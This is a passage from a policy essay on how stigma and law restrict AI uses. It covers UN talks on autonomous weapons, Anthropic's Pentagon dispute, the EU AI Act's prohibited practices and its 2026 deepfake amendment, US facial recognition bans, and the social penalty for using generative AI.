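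Campaigners reply to such doubts that a treaty would itself create much of the stigma, even among states that refused to join. They would welcome the support of Russia and the United States but do not consider it essential. In their view, a large group of governments could agree on a ban, and the others would gradually find the banned weapons embarrassing to use, sell or defend.

The 1997 landmine treaty is the campaigners' best evidence. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations, and the United States tried to weaken the text and never joined. Yet Rosert and Sauer (2020) credited the treaty with almost completely stopping the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines, and cited research that found even states outside the treaty tended to comply.

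The stigma against anti-personnel mines restrained governments for about 25 years but has proved weaker in a major war. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States decided to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine is a party to the treaty banning them. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia and feared invasion, announced that they were leaving the treaty.

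Violations of a treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to prove. Anyone who finds a mine in a field can photograph it and show who made it. After a drone strike, the wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target, so a government that broke the treaty might never face stigma for it.

### The review conference of November 2026

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and others resisted calls for binding limits, and the conference sent the subject back to a group of government experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that delegates were also unsure how far limits should go, because AI has both military and civilian uses.

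Support for a treaty grew in the following years. In 2020, only 30 CCW members backed a ban. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. The government experts had agreed on elements that the instrument might contain, but had not decided whether it should be binding.

The next review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Ukraine, whose army depends heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported such an instrument or were willing to accept one. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and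 any one of them could have blocked it under the consensus rule.

After talks that ran through the final night, the delegates settled on weaker wording. Some had objected to "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some newspapers nevertheless reported that the conference had opened formal negotiations. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form. They may recommend a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers, but they are not required to.

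Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", the Turkish news channel Anews reported. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the others. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and complained that delegates had kept campaigners out of many discussions.

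Supporters could now take the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations without the consent of the strongest military powers. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW because the supporters were few and had no influential leader. The first objection has largely disappeared, but the second remains because none of the seven sponsors is a leading maker of military AI. A treaty among willing states would therefore initially restrain mostly those with less to give up.

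CCW members have accepted since 2019 that people must remain responsible for the use of weapons, and the campaign's opponents do not defend killing without human responsibility. The dispute is mainly about whether existing law is enough. The campaign therefore has a modest shared norm to build on, but governments can easily endorse responsibility in general while rejecting any rule on how much control a soldier must have.

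### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also try to limit how it is used. Anthropic, an American AI company, makes a family of general-purpose models called Claude. The US Department of Defense began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in July it signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic. That September the department insisted that it be free to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes this account from the company's court filing.

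The two limits came from a different kind of objection than the campaign's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most capable AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Better models could remove that objection, but not the argument from human dignity. Amodei also accepted that the armed forces, not companies, make operational decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to unrestricted use.

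In March 2026 the department named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it has usually reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation because it violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", so the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to stop it from doing military work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply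 Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law concerned the company's actions rather than its motives. Their ruling covers work for the Defense Department and does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the judges had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to hear the case because it has reversed similar pro-government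 rulings three times since 2018.

Anthropic has kept its two limits but lost the customer they were meant to restrain. The department can buy models from other companies, so one supplier's refusal does not prevent the uses those limits rule out. Only a joint refusal by the main suppliers, or a law imposing the same limits on all of them, could do that.

Anthropic had more to lose by refusing because its product was general-purpose. It objected to two uses, but the department stopped using Claude entirely, even for routine work that nobody had disputed. A bombsight maker that refuses a military order loses one sale, whereas a supplier of a general-purpose model risks losing its business across the whole organization and among that organization's contractors.

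The department also stigmatised the company that refused. In the 1960s protesters tried to shame Dow Chemical for supplying napalm to the US government, whereas in 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a danger to national security for withholding part of its product. A defence ministry can attach real penalties to its labels. A company considering similar limits now has to weigh the disapproval of campaigners against that of a government that can cancel its contracts.

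## Practices prohibited by the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to people's safety and rights. Most uses carry few duties. Companies that sell riskier systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will have to meet rules on testing and human oversight from December 2027. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, lists the practices the law forbids outright. It is the fullest list of forbidden AI uses that any government has enacted, so it shows how the advice to target narrow uses works as law.

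The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed four prohibitions in April 2021. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) traces how the list grew to eight in the final version. An amendment in 2026 added two more.

Most of the prohibitions bind both providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them at work or in government. But the Act excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that exclusions of this kind apply to the prohibitions in Article 5 too. The Act therefore does not cover the autonomous weapons that diplomats have debated in Geneva.

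### The original eight prohibitions

Most of the eight prohibitions ban a technique only in a particular setting or for a particular purpose. Three also apply only to practices that involve some harm or unfair treatment.

| What the AI does | Setting or purpose | Harm required | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulates people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Distorting their decisions | Significant harm, actual or likely | None |
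| Exploits weakness due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Distorting their behaviour | Significant harm, actual or likely | None |
| Scores people over time on their behaviour or character | Any setting, public or private | Bad treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to where the data came from | None |
| Predicts whether a person will commit a crime | Judging by profiling or personality alone | None | Helping a person assess verifiable facts linked to a crime |
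| Collects face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | Building a face recognition database | None | None |
| Infers emotions | Workplaces, schools and universities | None | Medical or safety reasons |
| Sorts people by their faces or other biometric data | Deducing race, politics, union membership, religion, beliefs or sexuality | None | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, including by police |
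| Identifies people at a distance in real time | Policing public places | None | Three kinds of search, described below |

The two bans on distorting behaviour are the hardest to apply, because a regulator must show that the system impaired someone's choice and that significant harm followed or was likely. An advertisement that merely persuades people to buy shoes would not fall under either ban.

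The ban on collecting face images forbids a way of building a database, whatever the database is for, so a company could not defend itself by saying that its database helps to find missing children. The European objection to genetically modified crops also concerned how the crops were made.

The ban on predicting crime applies only to systems that meet three conditions at once, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. One condition is that the system relies solely on profiling or personality traits, so a police force can escape the ban by also relying on facts about a suspect's conduct. Software that predicts which streets will see burglaries is generally outside the ban as well, because it assesses places rather than people.

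### One face-analysis model in four uses

A face-analysis model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers. Other software can then compare that list with stored faces or use it to estimate something about the person. Suppose four customers buy the same model.

The first customer makes phones that compare the user's face with a single stored copy of the owner's and unlock if they match. This is lawful. The Act treats it as verification, which only confirms that people are who they claim to be, and distinguishes it from identifying strangers at a distance.

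The second is an employer who uses the model to rate how cheerful the staff look. Article 5 forbids this even if the workers consent. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the similar example of a call centre that tracks its employees' emotions. The reasons given in the Act's preamble include doubts that software can read emotions reliably across cultures and individuals, and the power that employers hold over workers. The ban doesn't cover customers, so a shop could use the same software on shoppers, though it would have to tell them and comply with data protection law.

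A haulage company, the third customer, uses the model to detect when a driver's eyes are closing. This is lawful because the preamble classifies fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and mentions tired drivers and pilots as examples. EU law also requires new cars to have a drowsiness warning. But if the company used the same camera to give lower ratings to drivers who looked irritable, it would be inferring emotions at work. It might claim the safety exception on the grounds that angry drivers are dangerous. A regulator would then have to decide whether the company was using the camera to prevent accidents or to manage its staff.

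The fourth customer is a police force that wants to search a crowd for a suspect. The Act forbids a live search unless an exception applies. The ban doesn't apply if officers search recorded footage some time later, although the Act has separate safeguards against indiscriminate surveillance.

An inspector could not tell which of these uses was lawful by examining only the model. Article 5 therefore defines its prohibitions by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But a regulator enforcing the ban on emotion recognition at work has less evidence than a chemical weapons inspector, because rating a worker's mood leaves no physical residue. Enforcement will probably depend on workers finding out and complaining.

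### Police use of live face recognition

The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on real-time biometric surveillance. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use* reports that Parliament gave up the complete ban in the deal reached that December. Parliament had considered accepting limited police use in return for concessions elsewhere, according to the same site's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*.

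The final text lets police identify people live in public places for three purposes:

- searching for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a person suspected of an offence on a list that includes murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

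A country must first pass a law allowing such searches. The police then have to assess the effect on people's rights and get permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without permission if they ask for it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and no one may make a decision that harms a person legally based on a match alone.

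Critics find these exceptions too wide. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), published on the German constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argues that the Act "still allows for a broad use" of such systems. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch describes the Act's forbidden practices as "(partially) prohibited". The cameras must scan everyone who walks past to find one suspect, and a city that installs them for a terrorist threat has them ready for other purposes. The permission rules limit when police may run a search, but they do not remove the equipment. Unlike the other seven bans, this one covers only use, so companies may still sell the software to police.

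Defenders can fairly argue that some exceptions are needed for emergencies in which most people would want the police to use the technology, but the list of offences also covers investigations in which nobody is in immediate danger.

### Sexual images and the 2026 amendment

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualized pictures of real people, including children. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays reporting by Politico, mentions fake images of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the tool, and French prosecutors searched the platform's Paris office, according to Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026).

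The EU was already revising the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant mainly to simplify the law and postpone parts of it. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 included no new prohibition. In February 2026, a coalition of children's and families' organizations led by 5Rights demanded one in a letter. The member states' governments and the Parliament each added one in March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Some lawmakers also had personal reasons to care, as a study by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation linked fifty members of the European Parliament to deepfake pornography, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

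The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two prohibitions that have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI that produces realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material, whether or not the child is real, with exceptions for police work and for testing a system's safeguards.

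A provider breaks these rules by selling a system whose purpose is to make such material, as "nudifier" apps do when they remove people's clothes in photographs. If a system has another purpose but users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to make such material without major technical changes, the provider must have reasonable safeguards, such as output filters, and must correct reported misuse. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) suggests that a provider would struggle to meet this test with only a clause in its terms of use. Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that Article 5 also applies to open-source systems.

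The second case goes further than the ban on blinding lasers, which depends on what the designers intended. The law makes a company responsible for foreseeable misuse of its general image generator, so the company can break the new rule without wanting anyone to use the tool to undress a stranger in an image.

A deployer breaks the rules only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The Act does not count private individuals acting for personal reasons as deployers. If a man at home uses an app to make a fake nude image from a colleague's photograph, he is therefore subject to national criminal law rather than the AI Act, which applies to the company that sold him the app.

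People who worked on the ban describe its target differently. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped to design it, told Entrevue that instead of reprimanding platforms "we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it". Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said that the rules concern a system's purpose and use, not the technology, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). Both are partly right, because the law removes nudifier apps themselves from the market, but its preamble leaves companies free to develop the underlying ability to generate and alter images.

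The ban also doesn't cover all the kinds of images involved in the scandal that prompted it. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. A fake picture of a politician in a bikini would therefore probably remain lawful under Article 5, though it might break other laws.

### Guidance and complaints about vagueness

The Commission published *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) on 4 February 2025, two days after the original bans began to apply. The guidelines do not bind courts. The Commission issued draft guidelines on the two new bans the day the bans took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply before the guidance is final.

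Some supporters of the bans complain that they are vague. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate quoted in Attack of the Fanboy, objects that victims must show they are identifiable in an image before the law protects them. The researcher Silvia Semenzin points out that people in different cultures disagree about what counts as intimate. The regulation partly addresses her concern by naming the body parts it covers, but this leaves out pictures that humiliate someone in another way.

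It is unclear to companies which safeguards count as "reasonable and adequate". Under the preamble, safeguards should match the state of the art, so the standard will rise as filters improve. This is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but a small company can't be sure in advance that it has done enough.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, complains that lawmakers rushed the new bans and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing Article 5. It also objects that European companies can still export systems that the Act bans in the EU.

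### Penalties and enforcement

Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. These are the highest fines in the Act, and authorities have been able to impose them since 2 August 2025.

About a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them, and described enforcement power as scattered among many national bodies. UA.News reported in December 2026 that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulators, more than a year after the deadline for appointing them, and that eleven countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission's AI Office directly supervises some systems, including some built into very large platforms,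 so it would probably handle a case about Grok.

The Commission has pursued AI-made sexual images under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X over Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December the Commission requested information from Google, Apple and Meta about what they were doing to keep nudifier apps off their services.

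On the same day, Agora Digitale Transformation could still reach nine of the ten nudifier websites most popular in the EU. Eighty-one members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate the providers and the platforms, app stores and advertising services that help them find customers. One day is too short to judge a ban, but many of these sites may operate from outside Europe, where fines are hard to collect. Regulators can more easily take action against app stores and search engines.

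The lack of announced cases doesn't show that the original eight bans failed. Companies may have quietly dropped banned products or never planned to sell them. Regulators may also have missed violations that nobody outside the companies could see.

### Whether disgust came before the law

The bans on sexual images followed existing disgust. Child sexual abuse material was already a serious crime, and the preamble to the new law describes non-consensual intimate images as sexual violence, which places a new product in an old category of wrongdoing, as happened earlier with poison gas. Demand did not protect apps for making pornographic deepfakes. Entrevue reports that people have downloaded them hundreds of millions of times, but hardly anyone was willing to defend them in public. Lawmakers took care not to ban image generators in general, which have many respectable users.

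Social scoring was also disreputable before 2025, largely because Europeans associated it with often exaggerated reports that China gave every citizen a single score. Few European companies wanted to build such a system. The closest European cases were narrower, such as a Dutch tax authority model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The ban's wording may cover some systems of that kind, so it could have more practical effect than its association with China suggests.

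Before the Act, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had fined the American company Clearview AI under data protection law for building its database by collecting faces indiscriminately. The Act turned these case-by-case judgements into a general ban.

Using AI to read workers' emotions is the best candidate for a practice that the law might make shameful, because companies were already selling it and many people had probably never thought about it. But some sellers had started to drop it before there was any law. In January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the Act, the American video interview software firm HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. To show that the ban created a stigma, researchers would need to find that Europeans now think worse of an employer who rates workers' moods, and did not before the ban.

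Police wanted live face recognition and could name crimes it might help solve. Public unease was strong enough to put the technology on Article 5's list of prohibited practices, but governments were unwilling to give it up, and it has the longest set of exceptions of any practice on the list.

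## Bans on facial recognition by cities, states and companies

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition. About twenty other cities and counties followed. In June 2020 IBM left the business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police. Some governments later backed away from their bans. The bans began as a moral protest against a technology that many people were already using to unlock their phones. They therefore test whether a rule can last when it restricts only one kind of user of a widely sold tool.

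### San Francisco's ordinance

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) makes it unlawful for a city department to obtain, keep, access or use face recognition technology or any information from it. The ban covers searches of recorded footage as well as live cameras, whereas the EU's AI Act bans only live identification by police. A department that receives a match by accident does not violate the ban if it did not ask for the match and reports it.

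Shops, landlords and residents can still use facial recognition. The ban also exempts federally regulated parts of the airport and port, and the district attorney and sheriff can claim an exemption for investigations by certifying in writing that they need it.

The supervisors said the danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". They expected the technology to worsen racial injustice and to threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring. The second objection would apply even to an error-free system. Because the supervisors weighed harms against benefits, their reasoning does not amount to a taboo. The coalition behind the law came closer to one when it called face surveillance "incompatible with a healthy democracy", in a statement published by the ACLU of Northern California. But Aaron Peskin, who wrote the law, insisted it was "not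 an anti-technology policy", according to FindLaw.

The ordinance covered verifying a person's identity as well as discovering it, so city departments could not lawfully own phones that unlocked by recognizing the user's face. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to let departments own such devices if they needed them for other reasons, could not delete the function and did not use it. City employees therefore have to unlock work phones with a passcode, though they may still use facial recognition on their personal phones.

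### Portland's wider ban

On 9 September 2020, the city council of Portland, Oregon, banned face recognition by city offices and, from January 2021, by private businesses in places open to the public. Hunton's *Portland, Oregon Becomes First Jurisdiction in U.S. to Ban the Commercial Use* (2020) notes that the ban on businesses covered stores, restaurants and hotels. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 a day, according to JD Supra's *Portland’s New Facial Recognition Ban Increases Litigation Risk, Creates Uncertainty*. People may still unlock their own phones with their faces.

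Few other cities restricted businesses in this way, and private use spread. Our Town Downtown's *Council Push to Ban Biometric Data Collection by Stores, Landlords Underway* reports that the supermarket chain Wegmans began collecting biometric data from New York customers in early 2026, saying it wanted to identify people already flagged for misconduct. The owner of Madison Square Garden had earlier used face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing his companies. New York's council held hearings in March 2026 on bills to stop stores and landlords from using the technology, but existing law only required businesses to put up a sign.

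### Unequal errors and a wrongful arrest

Portland justified its ban partly by the technology's errors. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* states that the technology has falsely identified women and people of colour "on a routine basis". The best-known early evidence came from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, though this is a different task from identifying people. The worst program misclassified 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

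In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published a study of how accurately facial recognition algorithms identify people. It tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. One test measured how often each algorithm wrongly matched photographs of two different people. Many algorithms made this mistake 10 to 100 times as often with Asian and African American faces as with white ones. In searches of a mugshot database, the kind police run, African American women had the highest rates of false matches. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups, so the technology does not have to be biased.

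NIST published its results after San Francisco had voted, but they helped later campaigns. So did the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb. In 2018 a thief stole five watches from a Detroit shop. Police had face recognition software run on a still from the security video, and it returned Williams's old driving licence photograph as a possible match. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft then picked Williams out of six photographs.

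In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in front of his wife and daughters. He spent 30 hours in jail (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026, *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*). When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show that it was someone else. Prosecutors dropped the case, and Detroit later paid $300,000 to settle his lawsuit. The software had wrongly matched Williams to the still, but the detectives were also at fault. They treated a contractor's choice of his photo as confirmation, although the contractor had been shown the photo because the software had picked out a lookalike.

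MacMillan (2024) reported in the *Washington Post* that police had wrongly arrested at least seven Americans, six of them Black, after face recognition searches. The true number is unknown because investigators rarely mention the searches in their reports, even where no law restricts such searches.

### The company decisions of June 2020

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests against police racism spread across the country. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their decisions between 8 and 11 June.

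| Company | Decision in June 2020 | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stopped offering general-purpose face recognition software | Won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometric system that was due to include face matching for police |
| Amazon | Suspended police use of its Rekognition software for one year | Extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021 but kept selling Rekognition to other customers |
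| Microsoft | Said it would not sell face recognition to US police until a national law governed it | Restricted other customers' access in 2022, and in 2024 barred US police from using its OpenAI service for face recognition |

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company would not condone the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. IBM defended its British contract by saying that the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance.

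The decisions probably cost the companies little. A sheriff's office in Oregon used Amazon's software, but a trial in Orlando had already failed because the city's cameras were incompatible with it, the ABA Journal reports. Police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, which several European authorities fined over its database of faces. Public anger thus seems to have influenced companies with many other customers and well-known brands to protect, and left the market to firms that depended more on police business.

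### Reversals in Virginia and New Orleans

Virginia's legislature banned local and campus police from using face recognition in 2021 unless a statute expressly allowed it, then reversed the policy a year later. The Virginia General Assembly's *VA SB741* (2022) permitted algorithms that had scored at least 98 per cent for "true positives" in a NIST test and whose performance varied little by race, skin tone or sex. It forbade live tracking and the use of a match to justify a warrant. Dave reports in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) that developers had little say in the original ban but sent well-prepared lobbyists the next time.

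A ban in New Orleans took effect in 2021, when homicides were already rising. By May 2022 the city had recorded 67 per cent more homicide reports over two years than over the previous two, and the police superintendent was asking the council to repeal the ban. In July 2022 the council allowed police to use facial recognition to search for suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that police had gone beyond this permission. A private network of cameras scanned passers-by and sent alerts to officers' phones when a face matched a watch list. The police chief paused the alerts in 2025.

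Few police departments in Virginia used face recognition once they were allowed to. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported using it in 2023 or 2024. In a follow-up survey, 151 of 154 departments said they had not used it. Two of the other three had not reported their use because they wanted to protect investigations, and the third did not know it had to report. Most non-users had never considered the technology, usually because they lacked money or had not thought of it. Negative public attitudes to surveillance were a less common reason, so stigma explains little of the low use.

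Virginia's 2022 act lifting the ban on facial recognition by local and campus police expired on 1 July 2026. The Code of Virginia's section on campus police, *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, has returned to the wording of the 2021 ban, and the ban on local police has presumably returned too. The bans seem to have returned because nobody renewed the 2022 act, rather than because of a new campaign.

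### Searches by other agencies

Police in a city with a ban can ask a neighbouring force to run a facial recognition search for them. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found that police in several cities believed they could use results from other agencies.

Austin, Texas, had tried to prevent this by banning both the technology and information obtained from it. Yet MacMillan found that Austin officers had received results from at least 13 searches by police in Leander, a suburb with access to Clearview, and had explicitly asked for at least six of them. "That's him! Thank you very much," one officer replied. Austin's police department said it had never authorized the searches and would review them.

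San Francisco's ordinance also covered facial recognition results obtained from other agencies. In a letter to the supervisors, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) admitted that two officers had made four requests to outside agencies in 2020 and 2021, none of which produced a match. In one case, a colleague recognized the suspect from an ordinary police alert. The department did not train staff on the ordinance until September 2020, fourteen months after it took effect. However, a bulletin had told all officers about the ban five months before the last two requests, so ignorance is a poor excuse for those. The city did not penalize the department. The campaign group Secure Justice later sued, alleging that the violations were more widespread, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

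The known violations are few for cities of this size, and the bans may have prevented many more searches. But most of the evidence comes from the department's own admissions and from emails that a newspaper obtained, and a search on another force's computer leaves little for the public to find.

### When the tool becomes ordinary

San Francisco has kept its ban on face recognition even as the technology has become familiar. In March 2024 the city's voters loosened the rules for other police surveillance, letting officers use new tools for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval, but the face recognition ban stayed in the city's Administrative Code.

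People may see no contradiction in unlocking a phone with their face and opposing police searches that use facial recognition. A phone only checks that the face belongs to its owner, who chose to turn the feature on. Many American airports compare a traveller's face with an identity document, and travellers can usually decline. Police compare a stranger's face with perhaps millions of others without asking that person.

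The wide market makes the ban easier to get round, as Leander's Clearview account shows. Police can also buy a substitute that a ban doesn't cover. In August 2026 San Francisco's police began using BriefCam, video analysis software that cost them $198,000 for three years. Their version has no face recognition, but Cybernews' *San Francisco wants to police its people with Israeli-made tech* reports that BriefCam can follow people by traits such as height, sex and race.

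### Laws in 2025 and 2026

Counts of the bans vary with what people include. In 2022 Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* counted 17 partial or total local bans and suggested that the movement had peaked. Two years later a trade association counted 21 cities and counties with bans, plus Vermont. Bans therefore remained despite the reversals, but states were mostly choosing milder restrictions. By early 2025 about fifteen states had laws limiting police use, typically by reserving searches for serious crimes, requiring a warrant or forbidding an arrest based on a match alone.

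At a public meeting in February 2026, Milwaukee police admitted that they were still relying on other agencies for facial recognition searches, without a formal policy. Residents testified for more than three hours, and one commissioner brought up the cost of Detroit's settlements. The next day the department stopped all use of facial recognition. It still considered the technology useful but said that public trust was "far more valuable" (Jannene, 2026, *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*).

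### Whether better accuracy weakened the objection

Face recognition improved greatly after 2019, and Dave reports that newer studies eased lawmakers' reservations. A Department of Homeland Security test published in 2022 found that performance varied little by skin tone and sex, though another federal agency reported that major tools still failed disproportionately on African Americans. Virginia's 98 per cent accuracy rule suggests that better accuracy made repeal easier to defend. But crime and lobbying were also rising, so better accuracy can't fully explain the repeals.

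The rule's true-positive standard also covered only searches for people who are in the database. If the culprit isn't there, the software may still return a lookalike, and a larger database contains more lookalikes. An algorithm that wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons would produce about ten false matches in a search of ten million photographs. Police also search with blurred video stills, which are harder to match than the clear photographs used in many tests.

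More accurate facial recognition does not address the fear of constant monitoring, and it makes such monitoring more effective. At the Milwaukee meeting, commissioner Bree Spencer said she would oppose the technology "even if" it were "the best thing ever", because residents did not want it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons face a similar choice between arguing that machines make mistakes and arguing that machines should never make certain decisions.

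The recent backlash against automatic licence plate readers shows that objections to surveillance can have little to do with error. Tempe, Arizona, banned its city departments from using them in October 2026. In November San Diego's council voted unanimously to withdraw its police department's authorization, five months after a majority had voted to keep the contract. The police said the cameras had helped them make 706 arrests since 2023. But according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026), they had also used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The police deny that this was misuse. The dispute was about whom the police had chosen to track, so more accurate cameras would not have settled it.

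## Stigma against generative AI among artists, writers and consumers

Generative AI, which produces text, pictures, music or computer code on request, is widely used. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Yet writers' organizations disqualify stories written with its help, video game players punish studios that promote it, and employees hide their use of it from colleagues. Experiments suggest that people think worse of someone who lets AI replace effort or care they expected from that person. They judge doctors and programmers this way as well as novelists, so the stigma seems to extend beyond work that people value because a person made it, without applying to AI itself. In parts of the creative world, the stigma has spread to any use of AI, however small.

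### How people judge colleagues who use AI

Stigma differs from dislike of AI in that it attaches to the people who use it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) examines what others think of those people. In one of its four experiments, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone about using it.

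Their fears were justified. Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from a coworker or from nobody. They rated the AI users lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others. The descriptions came in 384 versions, and the employee's age, gender and job made no difference.

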